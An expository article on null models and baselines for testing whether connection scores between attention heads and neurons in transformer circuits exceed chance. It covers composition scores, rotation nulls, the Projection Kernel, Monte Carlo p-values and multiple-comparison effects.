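# Null models and baselines for deciding whether circuit connections are real

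## Circuits, connection scores and null hypotheses

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal activity, which steps of computation produce its outputs. Much of their work describes transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as graphs. The nodes are components of the network, and each edge is a claimed connection from one component, the writer, to a later one, the reader. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in a text.

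Researchers often look for edges by scoring every candidate pair of components and drawing edges between the highest-scoring pairs. But some pairs will score highest even in a network that has learned nothing. A null model provides a comparison by generating data or networks that keep stated properties of the original, such as the sizes of its matrices, but lack the structure being tested. If the null model often produces scores as high as the observed one, the observed score is poor evidence for an edge.

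### The residual stream, heads and neurons

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Its width $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many circuit studies use. It starts as an embedding of the token (plus, in GPT-2, an embedding of the position). Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. Since components only ever add, the stream at position $i$ is a plain sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

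$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i),$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is the contribution of component $c$. The sum is exact, so a reader's input splits into contributions from identifiable writers. This way of describing transformers goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who also point out that the stream's coordinates have no special status. Rotate the stream together with every matrix that acts on it, and the model behaves exactly as before.

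Attention heads move information between positions. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each of size 768 × 64 in GPT-2 small. At position $i$ it computes a query, $W_Q^\top x_i$, and at each position $j$ up to $i$ a key, $W_K^\top x_j$, and a value, $W_V^\top x_j$. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ (here $\sqrt{64}$), says how well they match, and a softmax turns these matches into attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the stream. The four matrices matter only through two products:

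$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top.$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves. Both are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream. Two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

Neurons, which sit in the MLP layers between the attention layers, are simpler. Each neuron has one read direction $r$ and one write direction $w$. It computes $r^\top x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(r^\top x)\,w$ to the stream at the same position.

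### How one head feeds another

Suppose the name "Dursley" occurs twice in a text and the model splits it into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", a good guess for the next token is "ley". Two heads in different layers can produce that guess together:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a vector encoding "urs" to the stream at "ley".
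2. At the second "urs", an induction head forms a query that encodes "urs". Its key at the first "ley" encodes the token before it, which is also "urs". Query and key match, so the head attends to "ley".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "ley" forward and raises its logit.

The rule works for any two tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that models with one layer never form induction heads, because the mechanism needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The running example is the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head.

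That edge enters through the keys, and the algebra shows why it makes sense to treat keys separately from queries. Write the stream as the writer's contribution plus everything else, $x_j = a_j + e_j$. Here $a_j = W_{OV,w}u_j$ is what the writer adds, and $u_j$ is the attention-weighted average of the writer's own inputs. Put this into the reader's attention logit $\ell_{ij}$ and, as Wang shows, it splits exactly into four terms:

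$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\ell_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,a_j + a_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,e_j + a_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,a_j.$$

The first term does not involve the writer. The writer enters through the keys in the second term, through the queries in the third and through both in the last. The running example concerns the second term, which contains the product of the reader's QK matrix and the writer's OV matrix once $a_j$ is written out. A writer can also feed a reader's values, which changes the information the reader moves but not its attention. Elhage and colleagues named the three routes as follows.

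| Route | Matrix product | What the writer alters |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK,r}\,W_{OV,w}$ | which positions match, through the reader's keys |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK,r}^\top\,W_{OV,w}$ | what the reader looks for, through its queries |
| V-composition | $W_{OV,r}\,W_{OV,w}$ | what the reader moves once it attends |

The both-sides term gets no row because Wang proves that its normalised size can never exceed that of the K- or Q-composition term.

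### Evidence from weights, activations and interventions

The matrix products in the table come from the weights alone and describe what could pass between two heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang ranked all earlier heads by the strength of their K-composition into each of five induction heads. The previous-token head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) came first every time. This is a fairly impressive recovery of a known circuit, since the ranking used no information about behaviour. But it still shows only what Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic".

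Activations, the values a network computes on particular inputs, show what information actually passes. Olsson and colleagues use them to define induction heads. They run a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and look for heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely as the next output. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise scores heads on synthetic repeated sequences. Random tokens are a good choice because a head cannot score well on them by using learned patterns of which words usually follow which. But such scores describe only the heads at the two ends of the edge. A previous-token head and an induction head may both score highly even if the induction head gets its shifted keys from somewhere else. Evidence about the edge itself could include the size of the key-side term above,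 measured on actual text.

An intervention shows what affects the model's output. The usual kind is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zero or its average and measure how the predictions change. To test a single edge, they remove the writer's contribution from the reader's keys and leave it in place for every other reader. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers, and described their evidence as causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models.

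The three kinds of evidence can disagree. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a two-layer attention-only model through training. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose in the weights between steps 900 and 6,500, but the induction heads' characteristic attention pattern rose only after step 8,500. For a few thousand steps, the connection existed in the weights with little visible use. The lag is less clear for the first-layer heads that feed the induction heads, because some of them already attended somewhat more to the previous token in the earlier period. A head can also be active on an input yet make no difference when researchers ablate it, because other pathways compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this problem near the centre of its critique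 of the field's statistics.

### The composition score

The composition score reduces one of these matrix products to a number. For a reader with matrix $R$ and a writer with matrix $W$ it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ lies between 0 and 1. Take a stream of width 2 and a writer that writes only along the first axis. A reader that reads only that axis scores 1, and a reader of the other axis scores 0. A reader of both axes equally scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, even though it receives everything the writer sends. The score rewards selective listening as well as overlap.

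Wang applies the same formula to any writer and reader, under the name coupling coefficient. For two neurons it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the write direction and the read direction. For larger matrices

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\cos^2\theta_{k\ell},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared norm that lies along its $k$-th principal input direction, $q_\ell$ is the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between them.

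Elhage and colleagues introduced the score to find out which heads of a two-layer attention-only model work together. They computed it for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head, along all three routes. In their diagram of the results, the only connections that stood out were K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer induction heads. The researchers used the score to decide which heads to examine, then worked out what those heads did from their attention patterns on a page of *Harry Potter* and on repeated random tokens.

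Even this first use had a baseline. According to the diagram's caption, the plotted values "subtract off the empirical expected amount for random matrices of the same shapes", and most heads scored well below that amount. The correction is sensible but limited. It subtracts the average score of random matrices but doesn't account for their spread, so a positive remainder might fall within their ordinary variation or far outside it. The random matrices also match the trained weights only in shape.

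The diagram contained an error, which co-author Chris Olah explained in a later comment. To save computation, the group's software had reordered the matrices in each product. This leaves a trace or a set of eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change a Frobenius norm. As a result, the code accidentally measured how far an induction head's query draws on the subspace into which the previous-token head moves information. That quantity responds strongly to induction circuits and filters out most other composition. The central finding, K-composition with the previous-token head, remains in the corrected figure, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which the original diagram did not show.

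A low score can also mislead. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the experiment on a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads. Only one had a high composition score with the top induction head, but both stood out on a measure of pure subspace overlap. They attribute the difference to the weights $p_k$ and $q_\ell$, which let a few strong directions dominate $C$.

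### Testing a score against a null hypothesis

A statistical test formalizes the comparison with random matrices. It starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the output directions of the previous-token head and the key directions of the induction head are unrelated. The test statistic, here $C$, measures departure from that hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were true.

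Anyone with the model file knows the weights exactly, so a significance test on them involves no sampling error. All the randomness comes from the null model that the researcher chose. A p-value for an edge describes where a known number falls in the distribution that this null model produces, so it means little unless the null model is described. Greenland and colleagues' warnings about p-values also apply here. A small p-value does not show which assumption failed and is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large p-value does not show that there is no effect.

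The z-score expresses the same comparison in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{null mean}}{\text{null standard deviation}}.$$

The effect size is how large the departure from the null is, in meaningful units, regardless of how rare it would be by chance. Suppose random matrices give $C = 0.036$ on average with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a pair of heads scores 0.040. Then $z = 4$, which would be very rare by chance, but the pair composes only about a tenth more strongly than random matrices do. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviews studies finding that readers make fewer mistakes with effect sizes and intervals than with bare p-values. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. A test with low power will miss real edges, so failing to reject the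 null for a pair is only weak evidence that the pair has no edge.

Often no formula gives the null distribution, and researchers simulate it. They generate $B$ draws from the null model, compute the statistic on each, and count the number $b$ of draws at least as extreme as the observed value. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

The extra 1 counts the observed value itself. If the null hypothesis holds, the observed value is one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so the probability of $b$ or fewer draws above it is exactly $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The p-value therefore cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$. With 20 draws the minimum is $1/21$, about 0.048, so an edge that scores higher than all 20 random versions only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the test cannot reject the null hypothesis,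 however strong the edge.

Using $b/B$ as the p-value instead is wrong, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains for genomics, where the mistake was common. $b/B$ is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability, but using it as a p-value leaves out the error of the estimate. With $B = 20$ and a threshold of 0.05, a result passes when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21 (9.5%) under the null hypothesis. $b/B$ can also be exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that $(1+b)/(B+1)$ is exact when the draws are distinct from one another and from the original. Random rotations meet that condition because two of them practically never coincide. Shuffles of a short list can repeat, and then the formula is slightly conservative.

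### Four meanings of a "real" connection

Researchers use "real" to mean at least four different things when they describe an edge. The weakest is that the edge is **beyond chance**, meaning that the two heads align more closely than they would if randomly oriented. This standard is easy to meet in a trained network. Wang found that 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small, averaged over the three routes, lie at least two standard deviations above chance. A circuit diagram drawn by this standard would include about half of all possible edges, which is more than most people would want.

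A stricter claim is that the edge is **beyond what is typical of trained pairs**. This claim compares the edge with other pairs of heads in the same network, which share its general patterns of alignment. L4H11 ranks first among the writers into each induction head, which is a comparison of this kind, although the rank alone does not show how far ahead it is.

An edge may also be real because it is **causally used**, meaning that cutting it changes the model's output. An exceptional score does not establish causal use, nor is one required, since a modest alignment could carry a signal the output depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, such as showing that a concept can be decoded from a network and concluding that the network computes it.

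Lastly, an edge can be **uniquely identified**, meaning that no circuit without that edge explains the behaviour equally well. This is hard to establish because neural networks often contain several pathways that would each suffice. In the corrected diagram of the two-layer model, for example, two of the induction heads draw on more than one earlier head, so a circuit that shows only the previous-token head may reproduce the copying but give an incomplete account of where the keys come from.

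## How high a score chance alone gives

To check whether an edge's composition score is higher than chance would produce, a researcher needs the distribution of scores for components that point in random directions. In a residual stream of width 768, this distribution centres on about 0.036 for any pair of components, but its spread can differ seventyfold between kinds of pair. So a score of 0.045 is overwhelming evidence of alignment for some pairs and almost no evidence for others.

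### Two random directions

Two neurons are the simplest case, because each contributes a single direction and the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Hold the reader's direction fixed and choose the writer's at random from all directions in $d$-dimensional space, favouring none. A standard way to do this is to draw $d$ independent numbers $g_1,\dots,g_d$ from a normal distribution and use them as the coordinates of a vector. Since no direction is special, the reader's direction can serve as the first axis, and then

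$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_d^2}.$$

A ratio of this form follows a Beta distribution, here $\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$. Its mean is $1/d$, because the $d$ squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal means. The cosine itself is distributed symmetrically about zero, so it has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, where $d = 768$, the standard deviation is 0.036, so most random pairs of directions lie within about two degrees of perpendicular.

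The distribution of the cosine is close to a normal curve near its centre but has thinner tails. The exact probability that two random directions have an absolute cosine above 0.2 is $2.2\times10^{-8}$, while a normal curve with the same standard deviation gives $3.0\times10^{-8}$. For an absolute cosine above 0.3, the normal curve overestimates the probability by a factor of about five. The error is harmless for a single pair but matters when counting extreme values among hundreds of millions of pairs.

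The spread also depends on the width of the model. A cosine of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small, but 6.4 in Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has width 4,096. A cut-off that makes sense for one model can therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

### From directions to whole heads

A head reads and writes along many directions, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of the squared cosines $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ between the reader's input directions and the writer's output directions, as the previous section showed. Each squared cosine is weighted by the shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ of squared norm along its two directions.

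The rotation null applies a uniformly random rotation to one side and recomputes the score. Rotating the writer changes where its output directions point in the stream, but keeps them perpendicular to one another and leaves the writer's singular values unchanged. The shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ therefore stay fixed, and only the angles $\theta_{k\ell}$ change. Rotating the reader instead would give the same distribution of scores, because the score depends only on how the two sides are oriented relative to each other.

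The mean now takes one line. After a random rotation each output direction, considered alone, is a uniformly random direction, so each $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ averages $1/d$. The weights $p_kq_\ell$ sum to 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2]=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cdot\frac1d=\frac1d.$$

The result is exact for any singular values. Wang proves it using the fact that a matrix averaged over all rotations becomes a multiple of the identity. He also confirms it by sampling rotations for 20 combinations of reader and writer singular values. The same chance level therefore applies to two heads, two neurons, or a head and a neuron. The square root of $1/768$ is 0.036, the same number as before.

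### How the spread depends on the singular values

The spread around that mean differs much more from case to case than the mean does. $C^2$ is an average of squared cosines, so its spread shrinks as the number of terms grows. It averages 4,096 squared cosines if both sides divide their weight evenly among 64 directions, but only 16 squared cosines if each side has just four directions that matter.

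The effective rank puts a number on this. For the reader it is $n_R = 1/\sum_k p_k^2$, and for the writer $n_W = 1/\sum_\ell q_\ell^2$. A matrix that spreads its weight evenly over 64 directions has an effective rank of 64. A matrix with 64 nonzero singular values can have an effective rank of 4 if a few of them are much larger than the rest. Nobody has to compute the singular values to find it. With $G = R^\top R$ and $H = WW^\top$,

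$$\frac1{n_R}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}G^2}{(\operatorname{tr}G)^2},\qquad \frac1{n_W}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}H^2}{(\operatorname{tr}H)^2}.$$

In these terms, the exact variance that Wang derives is

$$\operatorname{Var}[C^2]=\frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\frac1{n_R}-\frac1d\right)\left(\frac1{n_W}-\frac1d\right).$$

The extremes are a useful check on the formula. When both effective ranks are 1, it reduces to the variance of the Beta distribution for two neurons. When either effective rank is $d$, the variance is zero, because rotating a component that treats every direction of the stream equally does not change the score.

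A pair with $C = 0.045$ in a stream of width 768 has a $C^2$ of 0.002025. The chance level is 0.001302, so $C^2$ exceeds chance by 0.000723. The standard deviation, and therefore the z-score, depends on the effective ranks.

| Effective rank of each side | Standard deviation of $C^2$ | $z$ when $C = 0.045$ | $C$ at which $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000026 | 27.4 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 0.000113 | 6.4 | 0.039 |
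| 4 | 0.000458 | 1.6 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.001838 | 0.4 | 0.071 |

A random rotation would essentially never score this high at an effective rank of 64. About 7% of random rotations would score at least this high at an effective rank of 4, and about 21% would for two neurons. A researcher who ranked these pairs by $C$ alone would place them side by side.

### Why a z-score is not an effect size

In every row of the table, $C^2$ is about 1.56 times the value expected by chance. The z-score rises from 0.4 to 27.4 only because the null distribution narrows.

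A large $z$ can go with a small effect in a real network too. Wang tested the connection from head L4H7 to head L8H10 in GPT-2 small and found $z = 15.7$. On the same scale, two heads with no overlap would have $z = -36$, so the null standard deviation is only $1/36$ of the chance level. The pair's $C^2$ is therefore $1 + 15.7/36$, or about 1.4, times the chance level. Its $C$ is about 0.043, which is only 20% higher than that of random matrices. The spread of this null corresponds to an effective rank of nearly 50 on each side, so the top row of the table is realistic.

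Ranking edges by $z$ favours heads with high effective ranks, because their null distributions are narrow, whereas ranking by $C$ favours pairs with a few dominant directions, which reach high scores by chance more often. Reporting $C$, or the ratio $dC^2$, next to $z$ lets readers see both how large the alignment is and how unusual it is.

### The Projection Kernel and its chance level

The Projection Kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap and ignores the singular values, which describe how strongly a head uses each direction within them. Yamagiwa and colleagues compute it, for example, between the subspace spanned by a writer's output matrix $W_O$ and the one spanned by a reader's key matrix $W_K$.

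The definition uses principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the two already chosen, and so on until $m$ angles describe two $m$-dimensional subspaces. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. The kernel is the sum of their squares:

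$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2.$$

The score runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. When the subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score equals the number of shared directions.

For random subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the mean and variance exactly and approximate the distribution with a normal curve:

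$$\mathrm{PK}\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{m^2}{d},\;\frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}\right).$$

With GPT-2 small's $m = 64$ and $d = 768$, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, where the maximum is 64. The researchers explain the mean by imagining red balls placed in 64 of 768 boxes, chosen at random, and then blue balls placed in 64 of the 768, again chosen at random. On average, $64^2/768 = 5.33$ boxes contain both colours.

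The analogy works for the mean but not for the spread. The number of two-coloured boxes has a standard deviation of about 2.1, twenty times that of the kernel. The kernel varies less because random subspaces overlap a little in many directions and these small overlaps average out, whereas each box either matches or doesn't. An overlap of 5.33 between two random heads is therefore the sum of many partial overlaps, not five shared directions. The smallest of their 64 principal angles still has a cosine of a little over 0.5, while the cosine between two single random directions almost never exceeds 0.2. A researcher who searches two heads' subspaces for the best-aligned pair of directions will therefore find one that looks impressive but may be due to chance.

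The formula's variance accounts for the constraints that perpendicular basis vectors place on one another. Treating all the entries of $U^\top U'$ as independent gives the simpler variance $2m^2/d^2$ and a standard deviation of 0.118 instead of 0.108. When Yamagiwa and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of random subspaces, the exact variance fit the results better than the simpler one.

This null is the rotation null in another form. The matrix $P = UU^\top$, which projects a vector onto a subspace, has $m$ singular values equal to 1 and no others, so its effective rank is $m$. Putting two such matrices into the composition score gives

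$$C(P',P)^2=\frac{\mathrm{PK}}{m^2}.$$

Multiplying the chance level $1/d$ by $m^2$ gives the kernel's mean. Multiplying the variance of $C^2$ by $m^4$, with both effective ranks set to $m$, gives

$$m^4\cdot\frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\frac1m-\frac1d\right)^2=\frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)},$$

which is the kernel's variance. In the top row of the earlier table, $C = 0.045$ corresponds to a kernel of 8.3 and the same z-score of 27.4. The kernel makes the effect size easier to picture, as about three more directions' worth of overlap than chance would give, out of a possible 64.

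The two measures can still disagree about real heads. The kernel for a key connection uses the writer's $W_O$ and the reader's $W_K$, while the composition score also uses the writer's $W_V$ and the reader's $W_Q$. Yamagiwa and colleagues use their normal curve mainly as a common reference for comparing types of weight pairing. They advise caution about significance tests based on it, because even the pairing whose scores came closest to random had a noticeably different spread.

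### Chance levels under other normalisations

Dividing the kernel by $m$ gives an overlap share between 0 and 1, whose chance level is $m/d$. For heads in GPT-2 small this is $64/768$, or 0.083. *Flag Varieties* (2026) finds that heads within each layer of a randomly initialised GPT-2 small have an average overlap of 0.083. In the trained GPT-2 small and in Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap exceeds the model's chance level in every layer, because training biases many heads toward the same directions.

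The same rule applies outside circuit diagrams. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measures the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two changes to a weight matrix. For a matrix with outputs of dimension $m$, the chance level is $16/m$. Overlaps between fine-tuning changes and random subspaces averaged 0.04 in one small language model and 0.02 in another. Because $m$ can vary between matrices in the same model, an average overlap needs a baseline averaged over the same matrices.

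In wide models the chance level is so small that dividing a score by it can give a very large ratio. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where chance gives an overlap share of 0.00078. Subspaces that encode a model's persona have an overlap share of 0.513 across topics such as medicine and finance, about 657 times the chance level. This clearly rules out random orientation, but it doesn't show that persona is special, because the corresponding subspaces for writing style (0.801) and topic (0.455) are also several hundred times above chance. The paper compares persona with style and topic in a separate permutation test, in which persona's overlap exceeds topic's but not style's.

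Some normalisations have no universal chance level. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the cosine between two Gram matrices,

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(GH)}{\lVert G\rVert_F\,\lVert H\rVert_F}.$$

This score has the same numerator as $C^2$, but its denominator uses Frobenius norms instead of traces. Its expected value under random rotation is $\sqrt{n_Rn_W}/d$, which depends on the effective ranks. For two random heads of width 128 in a stream of width 768, Bushnaq and colleagues put this value at about 0.143. The chance level of $C^2$ at the same width is 0.0013, so a value of 0.1 would be below chance for this score but about 77 times chance for $C^2$.

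The choice between $C^2$ and the cosine between Gram matrices depends partly on what should count as a connection. Wang considers a writer that writes equally to every direction of the stream and a reader that reads every direction equally. The cosine gives this pair the maximum score of 1, while $C^2$ gives it exactly $1/d$, the chance level. Wang prefers the $C^2$ score because the pair has no selective alignment. Since this pair scores at chance even though the reader reads every direction the writer writes to, a chance-level $C^2$ score is not evidence that two components are disconnected. A disconnected pair scores 0, which for heads can lie dozens of standard deviations below chance.

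### The largest score among many random pairs

The null so far applies to one pair chosen in advance. But researchers usually look at the highest scores among many pairs, and these are high even when every pair is random.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. Pairing each neuron with every neuron in a later layer gives 622,854,144 candidate pairs. The expected number of pairs whose absolute cosine exceeds a threshold $t$ is this total times the Beta tail probability $P(|\cos\theta|>t)$. Wang compares the expected counts with those in the trained model.

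| Absolute cosine above | Expected among random pairs | Found in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.25 | 0.0013 | 55,991 |
| 0.30 | 0.000000012 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | $4\times10^{-41}$ | 2,066 |

The distribution of the largest cosine follows from these tail probabilities. If the expected number of pairs above $t$ is $\lambda$, the probability that no pair exceeds $t$ is close to $e^{-\lambda}$. This probability is one half when $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which happens at $t = 0.217$, so the largest of the 622,854,144 random cosines has a median of 0.217. It stays below 0.231 in 95% of cases. The calculation treats all the cosines as independent. This is a very good approximation for random directions because any two of the cosines are independent, although the full set is not, since each neuron belongs to many pairs.

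A cosine of 0.217 is six standard deviations from zero. A pair of neurons chosen beforehand would have a probability of about one in a billion of scoring that high by chance, but 0.217 is the highest cosine expected from a search through every pair in an untrained network. Searching through heads has the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-2 small has 28,512 head-to-head candidates across all three routes, and if their null distributions were normal and the candidates independent, the highest z-score among them would have a median of about 4.1. Any cut-off for drawing edges therefore has to allow for the number of candidates.

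The counts in the table leave little doubt that some neurons in GPT-2 small align by more than chance. About 10,000 times as many pairs as expected by chance have a cosine above 0.2, and the largest cosine is 0.89. But these pairs make up only 0.02% of the candidates. In the middle of the distribution, the observed cosines closely match the random ones, and a robust estimate of their standard deviation is within 3% of $1/\sqrt d$. About one in 28 of the observed pairs above 0.15 could be due to chance. Above 0.23, the expected number of chance pairs is well below one, so a researcher can be confident that almost any observed pair is not explained by random orientation.

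### When to use a formula and when to sample rotations

For two neurons, the Beta distribution gives exact tail probabilities, so simulation is unnecessary. It would also be impractical, because reaching the p-value of a cosine of 0.217 by sampling would take roughly a billion rotations.

Two heads are an intermediate case. Their null distribution depends on the singular values of both sides and has no known general formula, but its mean and variance are exact. These are enough to compute a z-score, but a p-value also depends on the shape of the distribution. For the pair L4H7 and L8H10, Wang sampled 4,000 rotations and found a nearly symmetric distribution, with a skewness of 0.20 (a normal distribution has 0) and a standard deviation that matched the formula. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the shares of pairs beyond two standard deviations were within 0.1 percentage points of those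 from a simulation of 500 rotations.

That agreement justifies using the formula to describe the whole population of head pairs. It gives less support for using the formula far out in the tail, where a slight skew can change a tiny probability by a large factor. A z-score of 6 shows that random orientation is a very poor explanation, but the p-value of one in a billion from a normal table may be far from the true probability.

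Scores for pairs with low effective ranks depart much further from a normal curve. For two neurons, $C^2$ cannot fall more than 0.7 standard deviations below its mean, because it cannot be negative, so no neuron pair can reach $z = -2$, even if its directions are perpendicular. Random neuron pairs exceed $z = 2$ about 5% of the time, twice as often as they would under a normal curve. When a head has a few dominant singular values, sampling the pair's own null distribution is safer than converting its z-score to a p-value.

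Sampling takes three steps:

1. Fill a $d\times d$ matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution and make its columns orthonormal, using a procedure that produces every rotation $Q$ with equal probability.
2. Replace $H$ with $QHQ^\top$ and compute $C^2 = \operatorname{tr}(GQHQ^\top)/(\operatorname{tr}G\,\operatorname{tr}H)$.
3. Repeat with new rotations and compare the observed score with the sampled ones.

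If one side is a single neuron, the score depends on the rotation only through one random unit vector $u$, so each draw needs $d$ random numbers instead of a full $d\times d$ rotation. In this case $C^2$ equals $\sum_i\lambda_iu_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the other side's Gram matrix, scaled to sum to 1. For large matrices that many components read, such as the token embedding, Wang saves computation by rotating the matrix a few hundred times and reusing those rotations for every component.

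Researchers also have to sample when their measure has no convenient formula. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares small subspaces of a stream about 4,000 dimensions wide by their average principal angle. It draws 100 samples of random subspaces of matching rank and finds a baseline of about 88.7 degrees. An observed average of 80 degrees would be far closer than chance, even though it is almost perpendicular. The paper's second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the patterns of activations after projection onto two subspaces. Its random baseline, from 32 samples, is as high as about 0.2. This measure also depends on the activations, so the width of the stream and the rank of the subspaces are not enough to predict the baseline.

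The number of draws should depend on what the researcher wants to estimate. With 500 draws from a roughly normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is usually within about 3% of the true value, accurate enough for a z-score. But they cannot give a p-value below 0.002. For their diagram of a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged the scores of 64 pairs of random matrices and subtracted this average from each score. Sixty-four pairs are plenty for estimating a mean, but too few to test a single edge at a threshold of 0.01.

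## Norms and directions that many components share

Random rotation is a fair null model for an untrained network, because its weights point in random directions. After training, most heads no longer do this, and many use the same few directions of the residual stream. Two heads that both use one of these directions will overlap more than expected by chance, even if neither depends on the other. In a trained network, overlap above the random-rotation baseline is therefore not enough to justify drawing an edge between two heads.

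### A census of seven trained models

Wang scored every pairing of an earlier head with a later one in seven open models and compared each score with the rotation null for that pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs that scored at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage that scored at least two below. With random weights, each figure would be 2% or 3%.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition | Above or below, averaged over routes |
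|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 | 89 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 | 82 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 | 85 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 | 80 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 | 81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 | 70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 | 76 |

In GPT-2 small, 47% of pairs lie above chance and 42% below it, averaged over the three routes. Wang calls the first group super-coupled and the second avoidant.

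Very little overlap between two heads can produce a large z-score. The median z-score among the super-coupled K-composition pairs of GPT-2 small is 16. Two heads that weight their 64 directions equally, share exactly two of them, and are otherwise randomly oriented would score almost as high. Their Projection Kernel is $2 + 62^2/766 = 7.02$, where chance gives 5.33 with a standard deviation of 0.108, so $z = 15.6$. One shared direction gives $z = 7.8$. A typical super-coupled pair may therefore have about two directions in common, and we cannot tell from its score whether a hundred other heads use the same two.

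Avoidant pairs overlap less than random heads would, but few are close to disconnected. The median avoidant K-composition pair in GPT-2 small has $z = -8$, while two heads with no overlap would score around $-36$. V-composition is avoidant for at least half of the pairs in every model, and Wang does not settle why.

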